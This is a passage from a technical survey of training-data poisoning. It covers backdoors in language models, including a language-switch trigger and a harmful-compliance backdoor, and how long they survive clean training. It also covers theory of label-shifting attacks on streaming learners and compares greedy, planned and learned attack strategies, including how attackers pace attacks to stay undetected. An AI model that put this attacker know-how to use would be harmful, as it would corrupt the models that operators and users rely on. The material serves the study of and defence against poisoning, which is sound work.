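Language models also forget poisoned data, but some experiments suggest that they forget it much more slowly than the model in the linear example does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches, and trained each on ten poisoned batches.

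All three learned the backdoor to a high success rate within four batches. When the learning rate was the same, the amount of clean data the model had already seen made no difference. With the original learning rates, about the same number of batches was enough, though results were noisier at the earliest point. These tests measured success immediately after the poisoning, so they show that the model could learn the backdoor equally well at any stage, but not whether it would retain an early one until the end of training.

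Souly and colleagues tested retention separately by poisoning the latest version with five batches and then training on clean data for roughly the last 995 steps. The success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps would lower it about as much as going from 10 to 100. In the linear learner, by contrast, 100 clean steps remove more than 99.99% of the damage. When forgetting is slow, early poisoning wastes less of the budget, and a short period of clean training at the end protects the operator less.

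Early poisoning can even have an advantage, because later clean training can make the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the attack, the model sometimes also switched language in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which might expose the backdoor. Clean training quickly corrected these mistakes while most of the backdoor remained. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore poison early and accept some forgetting.

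How well the backdoor survived clean training also depended on how the poisoned samples were distributed. In three further tests, the backdoor worked almost perfectly before clean training began, then faded at different rates. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A single forgetting rate, like the 10% in the linear learner, can't describe this, and Souly and colleagues drew no general rule from so few cases.

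The attacker also needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same success rate when more of each batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so putting many samples in one batch partly wastes them. This favours spreading a budget over several updates, for a reason unrelated to squared costs.

Souly and colleagues also varied the order of the data when fine-tuning an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Mixing the poisoned samples evenly with the rest worked best, putting them all at the end worked if there were enough of them, and putting them all at the start mostly failed. Forgetting explains why the end was better than the start, but if it were the only factor, the end would also have been better than an even mixture. The need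 for repeated updates may explain part of the difference, and Souly and colleagues note that the outcome depends on the path training takes.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds evidence that a language model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training. Its experiments inserted gibberish or text in another language at a fixed rate and measured the damage at several checkpoints. The relationship between poison rate and damage varied across checkpoints and model sizes. Because the rate stayed constant within each run, the experiments don't identify the best time to attack. They suggest, however, that a schedule that assumes the model responds throughout training as it does at one checkpoint could spend the budget at the wrong times.

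## The long-run balance and the collapse of accuracy

In the endless attack on the linear learner with C = 1, the attacker eventually held both his action a and the model's relative distance d at 0.5. Margiotta and colleagues derived this balance for any C. They also proved that the learner's accuracy can collapse suddenly as the attack gets stronger, even though d changes smoothly. The numbers below are illustrations calculated from the equations of such models, not published measurements.

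### A teacher, a student and an attacker

The teacher in this model is a fixed linear function that supplies the clean label of every input. The student is the learner. It is also linear, and it takes one gradient step on the squared error for each batch in a stream. The attacker sits between the two and has a target function in mind. For each batch he picks one action a and passes on the labels

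(1 − a) × teacher's output + a × target's output

The attacker does not change the inputs, each of which is a long list of independent, normally distributed features. Physicists have long used teacher–student models to study learning, because an analyst who defines the teacher knows the right answer for every input and can measure exactly how far the student is from it.

The attacker's running cost is ½(1 − d)² + ½Ca², as in the earlier examples. The quantity (1 − d)² is the average squared gap between the student's outputs and the target's, divided by the average squared gap between the teacher's outputs and the target's.

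With very large batches, d drifts towards a constant action a and eventually settles there, and η only determines how soon. The equation d = a, which served earlier as a simplification, is therefore exact in the long run, and the attacker's best choice is the same as before:

d = a = 1/(1 + C)

The learning rate, the number of features and the teacher's own parameters have all dropped out. (The student here has no weight decay, which would add a second pull on d.)

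### From perfect accuracy to none

Let the target be the reversed classifier, which gives the teacher's output with the opposite sign. The student's output is then (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. If the sign of the output determines the class, as in the spam filter, the long-run results are:

| C | Long-run d | Student's output as a multiple of the teacher's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
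| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.476 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0% |

As d increases, the student's outputs shrink steadily and pass through zero at d = 0.5, where every answer switches from the right sign to the wrong one. The threshold is C = 1 because only an attacker with a smaller C finds it worthwhile to push a past 0.5. When a is exactly 0.5, the shifted labels are all zero and the student learns nothing from them. When a is larger, the labels have the wrong sign.

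An operator who watches only accuracy gets no warning of this. If η is 0.1 and the attacker holds a at 0.526 from a clean start, the student's accuracy is 100% after 28 steps and 0% after 29. The size of the outputs would reveal the attack much sooner, since it is down to 31% of its proper value after ten steps.

Accuracy jumps from 1 to 0 only if the target's weights point exactly opposite to the teacher's. If they point 170 degrees away, the student's weights rotate from one direction to the other without shrinking to zero, and accuracy is 69% at C = 1.1 and 36% at C = 0.9. With a target of the same length at right angles to the teacher, accuracy is 75% at C = 1 and never falls below 50%. If the target's outputs are twice as large as the teacher's, with the sign reversed, the student's answers flip at d = 1/3, so the attack succeeds at any C below 2.

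Random variation from finite batches also smooths the step in accuracy. It leaves the student with small random weights in directions unrelated to the task. When the student's main component is near zero, these weights determine its answers, so accuracy close to the threshold is about 50%.

### Why small batches help the attacker

For batches of P items, Margiotta and colleagues found a long-run average of

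d = 1/(1 + CP/(P + 2))

An attack on small batches therefore works as if C were lower:

| Batch size P | Effective cost as a multiple of C | d at C = 1 | Accuracy collapses when C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.505 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The attacker gains because he sees each batch before he chooses a. Shifting the labels moves the student much further when the teacher and the target disagree strongly on a batch than when they nearly agree. An action adds ½Ca² to the attacker's cost whatever the batch contains, so he does better to save his effort for batches with strong disagreement.

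In a stream where half the batches have an influence of 0.5 and half have 1.5, a constant action of 0.5 holds d at 0.5, and the average squared action is 0.25. Actions of 0.2 on the weak batches and 0.6 on the strong ones also hold d at 0.5, but lower the average squared action to 0.20. In general, the best action for a slowly learning student is proportional to the batch's influence, just as the best changes to a fixed dataset are proportional to the influence of each point. This divides the effective cost by the average squared influence. For normally distributed inputs that average is 1 + 2/P, which gives the factor P/(P + 2) in the formula. Large batches all have nearly the same influence, so the attacker gains little by varying the action.

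The advantage depends on how the attacker's perturbations are penalized. If the penalty were based on the squared distance by which the labels actually move, shifting a batch with strong disagreement would incur a proportionally larger penalty. The attacker's best action would then be constant, and d would be 1/(1 + C) for every batch size. The formula also allows actions above 1, which push a label past the target. With single items and C = 1, about 5% of items would get such an action, so capping actions at 1 would slightly lower the attacker's result.

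An attacker who can choose a separate action for every item regains the advantage at any batch size. He shifts the labels on which the teacher and target disagree most and barely changes the rest. If his cost is averaged over the items, the effective cost is C/3, as it is for batches of one, and at C = 1 he again reaches d = 0.75.

### Access to part of each batch

Often the attacker can reach only a fraction ρ of each batch. In large batches the average label then shifts by ρa, so d settles at ρa, and he has to use an action of d/ρ on each item he controls. He pays for a share ρ of the items, which comes to ½ρC(d/ρ)², or ½(C/ρ)d². Partial access thus raises the effective cost from C to C/ρ, as Margiotta and colleagues showed for large batches:

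d = 1/(1 + C/ρ)

When C = 1 and the attacker can access half of each batch, d falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The attacker can now reverse the classifier only if C is below ρ.

That condition can mislead because it permits exaggerated labels. With ρ = 0.1 and C = 0.05, the formula gives d = 0.67, but the attacker would need an action of 6.7, which means labels with the wrong sign and about 12 times too large. If the learner rejects labels more extreme than the target's, a cannot exceed 1 and d cannot exceed ρ. An attacker who controls less than half of each batch then never reverses the classifier, however small C is.

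Again, the attacker does not need to reverse a majority of the labels if he can choose which ones to reverse. Suppose he can reverse 10% of the labels in each batch. If he can reach only a random 10%, d settles at 0.1. If he can search the whole batch and reverse the labels for which the teacher's output is largest, d settles at 0.44. For a linear student that fits labels of +1 and −1 by squared error, reversing the labels of the 24% of items furthest from the class boundary is enough to bring its outputs to zero.

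El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, measured this difference on image classifiers. They set separate limits on the share of a batch that the attacker can reach and the share of those labels that the attacker can flip. Their attacker knows the model and flips the labels that most obstruct the next training step. With the product of the two shares fixed, reaching more of the batch often did more damage than flipping more labels within a smaller part of it. They attribute this to the larger pool being more likely to contain labels that do great harm when flipped. An attacker who can choose a separate action for every item benefits for the same reason. They found that their attacks generally lowered accuracy more than random flips of the same number of labels, and they report severe damage with as few as 5% of labels changed.

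### An attacker who discounts the future

The formula 1/(1 + C) assumes that the attacker gives most weight to the long run. An attacker who discounts later steps by a factor γ per step accepts less damage, because much of an action's benefit comes late.

One extra unit of action raises the next model's d by η, and each later update preserves a share 1 − η of that gain. Added up over all later models, with discounting, the extra unit is worth k(1 − d), where

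k = γη/(1 − γ(1 − η))

Near its long-run value, a equals d, and the marginal perturbation cost is Cd. The two balance at

d = k/(k + C)

Without discounting, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With γ = 0.995, η = 0.02 and C = 1, k is 0.80 and d is 0.44, so accuracy stays at 100%. The undiscounted formula puts the student exactly on the threshold at the same C. With this discounting, accuracy collapses only if C is below 0.80.

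The size of the correction depends on how the attacker's horizon compares with the learner's memory. With γ = 0.995, the attacker's effective horizon is 200 steps, and with η = 0.02, the learner forgets over about 50 steps. For the same attacker and C = 1, a fast learner with η = 0.1 ends at d = 0.49, while a slow learner with η = 0.001 ends at only d = 0.14. The long-run balance is independent of the learning rate only if the attacker is patient enough to wait for the slow learner to change.

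Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, avoid the correction by judging the attacker on his average success over an endless attack, so the start of the attack has no weight. Their simplest learner estimates the mean of a data stream by the same rule as the linear student, moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new value. Each value comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε. He faces no penalty for changing the data, but his values must stay within a given distance of the true mean. If he always chooses values at that limit, in the same direction, he shifts the average estimate by ε times the distance. This kind of estimate has no sign that the attack could flip, and the shift grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction.

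### Experiments on images

Margiotta and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from LeNet, an early convolutional network with few layers, to the much larger ResNet and VGG. The labels were soft, meaning they could take values between the classes, so the attacker could shift them by degrees, as in the theory. In the large networks, only the last layer learned from the stream.

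The results agreed with the theory only qualitatively. Accuracy fell abruptly once the attack was strong enough, and greedy attacks were especially efficient when the data arrived in small batches. The derivation does not establish a threshold of C = 1 or a batch-size effect of P/(P + 2) for a neural network, because pixels are not independent normal features and the network's output is not a linear function of them.

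The large networks are also limited evidence about deep learning, because only their last layer learns. The earlier layers convert each image into features in a fixed way, and the attack targets a simple classifier on those features, which is close to the model in the theory. A network that adjusts all its layers could respond differently, as in the accumulative attack, where a long preparation made a single clean batch destructive.

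The collapse does not require soft labels. Someone who has to tick "cat" or "dog" cannot submit a label 55% of the way between them, but flipping a random 55% of the labels has the same average effect on a large batch as shifting every label by 0.55. The perturbation cost, however, then grows in proportion to the number of flips instead of with its square. If the attacker assigns a cost of c to flipping the whole batch, he minimises ½(1 − a)² + ca by flipping a share a = 1 − c of the labels. The collapse still comes at d = 0.5 because the reversed target sets that threshold, but the attacker's cost formula determines how low c must be to reach it, which here is below 0.5.

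### Thresholds in later work

Later experiments also contain sudden collapses, though not at one half. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a small quantum classifier learned to separate network attacks from harmless traffic. Changing 56 or 113 of the 1,134 attack labels in the training pool to "benign" let no attacks through, but changing 170 (15%) let through 38.7% of attacks. A cut-off on a smoothly changing score would produce this pattern, but so would a steep curve, since the experiment covers only three poison rates. There is no reason to expect the change at one half, because the labels were flipped in only one direction, which shifts the boundary between the classes instead of reversing the classifier.

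Language models give a more detailed picture. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about a small set of well-established facts. A chosen share of the texts stated a plausible false answer. These are the shares of responses in which the models then gave the false answer:

| Share of texts with the false answer | False responses |
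|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The averages rise without a jump at 50%. During training, however, preferences between the true and false answer tended to stay stable for long stretches and then switch quickly. Training on only false texts produced a visible shift after about 1,000 steps.

The teacher–student model offers a possible way to reconcile both observations. Churina and colleagues define a preference as the sign of the difference between two log-probabilities, and this sign can flip suddenly while the difference changes gradually. If the facts start with different margins, they flip at different times and at different poisoned fractions, so the average changes more smoothly. The linear student's answers don't flip at different times, because one number, d, determines the sign of them all. Churina and colleagues found that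 some facts were much more susceptible than others under identical exposure, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The threshold may not appear at all if the measure of damage is continuous. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text (high perplexity means that a model predicts text poorly) and found that it approximately followed a power law in the poisoned fraction. The linear student's squared error on clean inputs also changes smoothly. It is proportional to d², and if an attacker with access to a fraction ρ always uses a = 1, doubling ρ quadruples the error, with no threshold at d = 0.5.

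Halder and colleagues proved that this square law holds generally when the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around the clean optimum. When the poisoned fraction is small, the parameters shift in proportion to it. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises roughly with the square of that shift. The language models did not follow this law, as their exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that training ends before the language models have fully learned the directions in which their loss barely curves, and that poisoned data has an unusually large effect there. No attacker chose the corrupted text to serve a target, so the power law describes the general decline in quality. It does not establish whether a targeted attack on the same models would have a threshold.

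Feedback can also create a threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with a bank of examples, and that keep adding newly accepted inputs to the bank. Each foreign item admitted makes it easier for similar ones to enter. In the measurements, the foreign share among new admissions rose by about 0.947 for each unit of foreign share already in the bank. This feedback multiplies the initial leak by 1/(1 − 0.947), or about 19. If 1% of admissions to a clean bank are foreign, the bank ends up about 19% foreign, and a leak above 5.3% eventually fills it completely. In the teacher–student model, by contrast, d stays moderate at the threshold and only the sign of the answers changes. The paper attributes the strong feedback to the detector's admission rule, so other designs could be safer.

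The threshold at C = 1 also applies only to an attacker who changes labels. *The poison of dimensionality*, a 2024 paper, argues that attackers who also choose the features are far more dangerous when a model has many parameters. In a space of D dimensions, the gradient from an honest item is usually almost at right angles to the direction the learner should move, so each honest item helps only a little. An attacker can build items whose gradients point exactly where he wants. By this argument, each such item has about √D times the influence of an honest item or a flipped label. With D = 10,000, a hundred freely chosen items could offset about 10,000 honest ones.

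## Greedy, planned and learned attacks compared

An attacker who knows the best long-run balance still needs a rule for choosing what to do when a batch arrives. Researchers have compared five kinds of rule, which differ in how far ahead the attacker looks and how much of the stream he knows. The two main comparisons seem to contradict each other. The greedy attack barely works in one, but in the other it does almost as well as an attack planned by someone who knows the whole stream in advance.

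### Five ways to choose the next change

The simplest attack is a constant attack, which uses the same action on every batch. To choose the action, the attacker samples artificial streams from data he has already seen, simulates the learner on them with different actions, and keeps the action with the lowest total cost.

A greedy attacker uses the incoming batch and the learner's current parameters to compute the next model that each possible change would produce. The attacker then picks the change that minimizes the sum of the perturbation cost and the next model's attack objective. In Margiotta and colleagues' version, the greedy attacker tries a grid of values for a single number, the action a, and estimates the next model's attack objective on stored past inputs.

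A planning attacker uses model predictive control, a method that engineers also apply to cars, aircraft and chemical plants. For every new item he goes through these steps:

1. Estimate from the data so far which items are likely to come.
2. Draw one possible sequence of the next h items, where h is the look-ahead.
3. Simulate the learner on that sequence and adjust all h items together until the total cost stops falling.
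4. Pass the first altered item to the learner and throw away the rest of the plan.
5. Plan again when the next real item arrives.

The real items will differ from the imagined ones, but replanning keeps the errors from accumulating. Zhang and colleagues found that one imagined sequence per step was enough.

In a learned attack, the attacker does most of the computation beforehand by training a policy with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues used a method with two neural networks. The actor takes the current model and the incoming item and proposes an altered item, and the critic estimates the total future cost of that proposal. Training uses the critic's gradient to improve the actor. Margiotta and colleagues used TD3, a later refinement of this method. During the attack, the attacker only has to run the actor once per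 item.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this training doesn't require a formula for the learner's update, so it also works for an attacker who doesn't know the update rule. The attacker still needs a learner to train against. The actor also takes the learner's current parameters as input at every step, so an attacker who can't read them would need a different policy.

The clairvoyant attacker knows the entire data stream in advance and chooses all his actions in one optimisation. This problem is generally not convex, so even his solution may be only a local optimum.

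| Attack | What the attacker needs during the attack | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The chosen action | Simulations beforehand |
| Greedy | Update rule, current model, incoming item | A small optimisation for every item |
| Planned | The same, plus a sample of past data | A large optimisation for every item |
| Learned | Current model, incoming item | Long training beforehand, then very little |
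| Clairvoyant | Update rule, starting model, whole stream | One very large optimisation |

### A clustering test where planning wins

Zhang and colleagues first compared the attacks on a problem small enough to plot. The stream consists of single numbers from two overlapping groups, centred on −1 and 1. The learner keeps two cluster centres and moves both slightly towards each new number, with the nearer centre moving more. The centres start at −2 and 2, and without an attack they drift to −1 and 1. The attacker wants to push them the other way, to −3 and 3.

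These are the total costs after 500 steps, with later steps discounted:

| Attack | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned | 1,267 |
| Planned | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attack achieved 11% of the reduction that the clairvoyant attack achieved, while the planned and learned attacks both achieved more than 99%. Knowing the future stream was therefore worth very little here. The planning attacker needed to know how the learner would respond over many steps, and a rough idea of the data was good enough. (The look-ahead was 100 steps according to the text, although the chart in the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 gives it as 80.)

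The greedy attacker altered each number only slightly. This minimised its immediate objective, but the centres never got near their targets. The other attackers accepted high values of that objective at the start to move the centres quickly, and then needed only smaller changes to hold them in place.

### Ten tasks on real data

Zhang and colleagues then ran the attacks on ten tasks with real data. Five used logistic regression, where the attacker altered the features and left the labels alone, and five used clustering:

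| Learner | Dataset | Features | Clusters | Look-ahead of the planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 4 | – | 80 |
| Logistic regression | Breast cancer | 9 | – | 80 |
| Logistic regression | Fetal heart monitoring | 25 | – | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Sonar | 60, reduced to 30 | – | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Digits 1 and 7 | 784, reduced to 30 | – | 20 |
| Clustering | Students' knowledge | 6 | 2 | 80 |
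| Clustering | Breast cancer | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| Clustering | Seeds | 8 | 3 | 80 |
| Clustering | Hand postures | 11 | 5 | 80 |
| Clustering | Digits 1 and 7 | 784, reduced to 30 | 2 | 80 |

Each stream had 300 steps, and the starting model and target were random. The planned and learned attacks each had access to 1,000 items in advance. The learned policy was trained once, before the attack, and then stayed fixed.

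The clairvoyant attack had the lowest total cost on all ten tasks. The planned attack matched it on the seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead, and the learned attack came close on most tasks. The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack on every task.

On the other three tasks, the largest logistic regression ones, the planned attack could look only 20 steps ahead, and the learned attack beat it. Training the learned policy took 24 hours on a desktop processor. Zhang and colleagues gave the planned attack the same total time, or just under five minutes per item, which wasn't enough to look 80 steps ahead on these tasks. They describe the shorter plans as somewhere between greedy and optimal behaviour. However, they didn't run both look-aheads on the same task, so it's unclear how much of the planned attack's shortfall came from the shorter look-ahead and how much from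 the tasks themselves.

The planned and learned attacks again incurred high costs at the beginning. On four of the logistic regression tasks, their cumulative cost rose steeply over roughly the first 50 steps, exceeding that of both the greedy attack and no attack. It then began to fall much faster. If the operator discovers such an attack at step 50, the attacker has incurred the early cost without the later benefit and would have been better off leaving the data alone.

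In the published version, Zhang and colleagues recommend planning for moderately sized problems where the learner updates rarely, for instance once a day, and a learned policy for large problems with frequent updates.

The greedy results for logistic regression have a puzzling feature. The cost at each step, as the paper writes it, is

−λ × cosine similarity(θₜ, target) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where x is the clean item, x′ the altered one and θₜ the current model. When the attacker chooses x′, the current model is already fixed, so the first term is the same whatever he does. The second term is smallest when x′ = x. Read literally, the greedy rule therefore never alters anything, and its cost should equal the cost of no attack exactly. The formula for clustering doesn't have this problem, because it measures the distance of the updated centres from their targets. Since the paper describes greedy as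 slightly better than no attack on every task, its code may have used the updated model for logistic regression too, or the description may be loose. In either case the greedy attack in these experiments gave very little weight to the future, or none.

### A comparison where greedy comes close to the best

Margiotta and colleagues noticed that an action has no immediate effect on the learner, so they defined a greedy attacker as one who minimises

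perturbation cost now + w × attack objective of the next model

The attacker chooses the weight w before the attack by trying several values on simulated streams. The learner is the student from the teacher–student model, with ten input features.

On single-item batches with C = 1, the clairvoyant attack had the lowest average running cost, followed closely by the greedy attack, then the policy trained by reinforcement learning, and finally the constant attack. The averages cover the last 1,000 steps of 100,000-step streams, after the student had settled down. The order was the same for a student that passes its output through an S-shaped function.

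Margiotta and colleagues also compared greedy and clairvoyant actions on the same stream, item by item. Most pairs of actions were nearly equal, and the student followed almost the same path under both attacks. The greedy actions were usually somewhat larger, except at steps where the clairvoyant action was very large. A clairvoyant attacker can save effort on ordinary items and use it when an especially useful one arrives.

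The learned policy did worse than greedy because it started with less information. The greedy attacker knows the learner's update rule and can calculate the next model, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent has to find out how the learner behaves by trial and error. A single training episode lasted 40,000 learner steps, and the agent needed many episodes.

### The weight on the next model

The linear learner shows how both papers can be right. Its relative distance d moves a fraction η of the way towards the action a at each step. A greedy attacker with weight w minimises

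½Ca² + ½w(1 − d_next)²

Raising a by one unit raises the next d by η, so at the minimum Ca = wη(1 − d_next). When the learner settles, a and d are equal, which gives

d = wη / (wη + C)

Take C = 1 and η = 0.02, values for which the best long-run d is 0.5. With a weight of 1, the greedy attacker settles at d = 0.02 and the attack has almost no effect. With a weight of 1/η, which is 50, he settles at exactly 0.5. (This is an illustrative calculation, as are the others for this learner below.)

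The weight matters so much because the learner forgets slowly, so an action's total benefit over all later models is 50 times its benefit to the next one. An attacker with a weight of 1 counts the full penalty for his action but only 2% of its benefit. In the long run he lowers his running cost from 0.5 to 0.48, which is about 8% of the possible reduction and not far from the 11% that greedy achieved in the clustering test.

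Margiotta and colleagues derived the same weight for large batches by requiring the greedy attack to end at the best long-run balance. Their formula is the number of features divided by the learning rate, because their learner's update divides by the number of features. With their settings, this also gives 50. In their simulations, this weight was close to the best one for small batches too. An attacker who discounts later steps should use a smaller weight. A discount factor of 0.995 lowers it from 50 to 40.

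A larger weight does roughly the same job as a longer look-ahead. If the attacker keeps a weight of 1 but plans h steps ahead and replans at every step, the linear learner with C = 1 and η = 0.02 settles here:

| Look-ahead h | Long-run d |
|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.50 |

An attacker who plans 20 steps ahead ends up about halfway between doing nothing and the optimum, which fits the description of short-sighted plans as a mix of greedy and optimal behaviour. A greedy attacker with the right weight reaches 0.5 while simulating only one update.

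A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the right weight would also have made the greedy attack nearly as good as the planned one in the clustering test. The calculation assumes that each number affects only the centre of its own group, and it replaces the random numbers with their averages. Its totals for no attack, the greedy attack and the planned attack are within 1% of the published ones. In this simplified version, the greedy attacker moves each number by only about a tenth of the distance between the centre and its target, while the best attacker starts by moving numbers by nearly 4 and comes down to about 1.7. If the greedy attacker multiplies the attack objective by 50, the total cost falls to just under 1,300, compared with 1,265 for the planned attack.

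The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "greedy" means. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who values the next model as if it were the last, while Margiotta and colleagues tested one who also considers everything that follows from that model. In dynamic programming terms, the second attacker replaces the unknown value function with a fixed multiple of the attack objective. Choosing that multiple takes some foresight, even though the attacker simulates only one step when he acts.

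The papers also measured different things, which favoured greedy in the later one. Margiotta and colleagues counted only the settled state, where the weighted greedy rule is exact for large batches. Zhang and colleagues counted every step and discounted later ones, so the start of the attack mattered much more. The weighted rule is slightly suboptimal at the start. With η = 0.1 and a clean model, its first action is 0.91, while the best is 0.69. In the linear learner, this adds only about 0.07 to the total cost of an endless attack, less than a third of the long-run cost of a single step. Nobody has reported a weighted greedy attack on the logistic regression tasks, where the attacker changes features and the learner's response is less regular.

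### Choosing which rounds to attack

All these attackers may alter every item if they accept the penalty for doing so. An attacker with a fixed number of alterations must also decide, as each item arrives, whether to use one now or wait for a better opportunity.

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, studied this decision for contextual bandits. In each round, a contextual bandit receives a description of every option (the context), picks one, and learns from the reward for that option only. A restaurant recommendation service could work this way. The attacker slightly alters the descriptions before the learner chooses, so that it picks a bad option and trains on false data. He can see the clean descriptions and the learner's choices, but not its rewards or parameters. He uses these observations to build a substitute model that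 predicts the learner's choices, and refits it every 100 rounds because the learner keeps changing.

For each round, the attacker calculates a score from three estimates:

- the chance that an attack would change the learner's choice, judged from similar rounds he attacked before
- the gap in reward between the best and the worst option
- how ordinary the round would look to a defence that distrusts unusual inputs

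The score is the smallest of the three weighted estimates, so one low estimate is enough to rule out a round. The weights favour impact while the budget is plentiful and stealth when it runs low.

The attacker then attacks if the score is in the top b/n of all scores so far, where b is the number of attacks he has left and n is the number of rounds left. With 200 attacks for 5,000 rounds, he starts by attacking the top 4%. If he has only 50 attacks left at the halfway point, he attacks the top 2%, and if he has 150 left, he attacks the top 6%. This rule spreads out his attacks without requiring him to know which rounds are still to come.

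The attacker uses a second bandit algorithm to decide how to carry out each attack. It sets three weights that balance the attack's success against two ways it could stand out, through statistically odd data or abrupt changes from one attack to the next. This is the "nested bandit" of the title.

Telikani and Gandomi compared several ways of choosing which rounds to attack, using Yelp restaurant ratings and a budget of 200 attacks against a learner designed to resist corrupted data. Regret is the reward the learner loses by not picking the best option, so high regret means a successful attack.

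| Rule for choosing rounds | Rounds attacked | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 289 |
| Score above a fixed threshold | 143 | 378 |
| Usually when the score is above average | 189 | 448 |
| Score in the top b/n | 197 | 673 |
| The 200 highest scores, chosen in hindsight | 200 | 712 |

Choosing which rounds to attack more than doubled the damage compared with random timing. The top-b/n rule reached 94% of the result achieved with hindsight, a gap smaller than the reported spread between runs. Attacking all 5,000 rounds raised regret only to 721 but raised the detection rate from 19% to 42%. Leaving stealth out of the score gave a regret of 601 and a detection rate of 28%.

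Each option's reward is either 0 or 1, so the learner can lose at most 1 per round. The 197 attacked rounds can therefore account for at most 197 of the 673 in lost reward. The rest must come from lasting damage to the model or from mistakes the learner would have made anyway, and the table doesn't separate the two.

The advantage over earlier attacks is also uncertain. Telikani and Gandomi compared their attack with five baselines, three from earlier work on contextual bandits and two adapted from attacks on image classifiers and graph networks, and report that it caused 2.8 times as much regret. But their table of budgets gives a regret of 393 instead of 673 for the same attack, learner and dataset, again with 200 attacks. The best baseline in that table causes a regret of 231, so the attack caused either 1.7 or 2.9 times as much, depending on which figure is right. Two of the baselines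 are described as attacking every round, so it is unclear what an equal budget meant for them.

The tests covered five learners and three datasets: Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and a collection of real and fake news articles. The attacks did the most damage to two learners without special protection. They did consistently less damage to a learner that chooses partly at random, probably because pushing one option slightly ahead of another doesn't guarantee that this learner picks it.

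This attacker paces his attacks but is greedy about training. He alters a round to make the learner choose badly in that round, and his score has no term for how the false data will affect later models. It lacks the long-run weight that made such a difference to greedy attacks on the linear learner. An attacker who included that weight might use more of his budget on rounds that teach the learner something false, even if they do little immediate damage.

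### What fails on large networks

The clairvoyant attack is the first to become too hard to compute as the learner grows. Margiotta and colleagues had to leave it out for a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units, because the optimisation problem over a whole stream was too non-convex to solve.

Reinforcement learning was difficult to apply to the same network because the policy takes the learner's parameters as input, and even this small network has 1,100. Margiotta and colleagues therefore let the agent observe only the 100 weights of the output layer. They consider the method impractical for large architectures.

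An attacker who plans doesn't need to learn a policy for every possible model, but for each item he must simulate h updates of the learner many times. Zhang and colleagues' learners had at most 60 parameters, and some of the optimisations were already too slow with a look-ahead of 80 updates. For a network with a million parameters, simulating 80 updates would produce 80 million intermediate values, which the attacker would have to recompute whenever he adjusted the plan.

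The greedy attack copes better with large networks. If the attacker changes labels by a single number a, he only needs to simulate one update for each value he tries, however many parameters the network has. This is why Margiotta and colleagues used only greedy attacks on image classifiers. Finding the weight is harder, because the attacker has to simulate long streams for every candidate value. The theoretical weight for a linear learner is a good first guess for other learners. But for LeNet, where all the layers kept learning, calibration took so long that Margiotta and colleagues report single runs instead of averages over ten. They add that the attack itself slows the learner's dynamics, so an attacker of a complex network has to simulate even longer to see where the network ends up.

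Another option is to reduce what the attack has to learn. Telikani and Gandomi's algorithm chooses only three numbers, based on five features that summarize each option. When they gave it the raw 20-number description instead, regret fell from 673 to 287. The networks they attacked were still small, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

A well-chosen weight also can't help if the attack objective doesn't capture damage before it occurs. A greedy attacker who measures success by the next model's accuracy would see no benefit in the quiet phase of an accumulative attack, and giving that zero benefit a weight of 50 would still yield zero. Pang and colleagues' greedy steps work only because their objective rewards sensitivity to the trigger batch.

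## How the learner's regularisation changes the attack

The student that Margiotta and colleagues analysed has no regularisation, so in the long run it converges to whichever model fits its labels. Most operators regularise their learners. The effect of a penalty of strength κ on the attack depends on whether it pulls the learner towards a trusted clean model, zero or the learner's own previous state. The calculations for the linear learner below are illustrations, not published results.

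### A pull towards a trusted model

Suppose the operator has a clean model, trained on carefully checked data, and adds the penalty (κ/2)d² to the learner's loss. The learner's rule becomes

d(t+1) = (1 − η(1 + κ))d(t) + ηa(t)

A constant action a now takes the learner only to d = a/(1 + κ). To hold it at a given d, the attacker needs an action of (1 + κ)d, so his running cost is ½(1 − d)² + ½C(1 + κ)²d². This is lowest at

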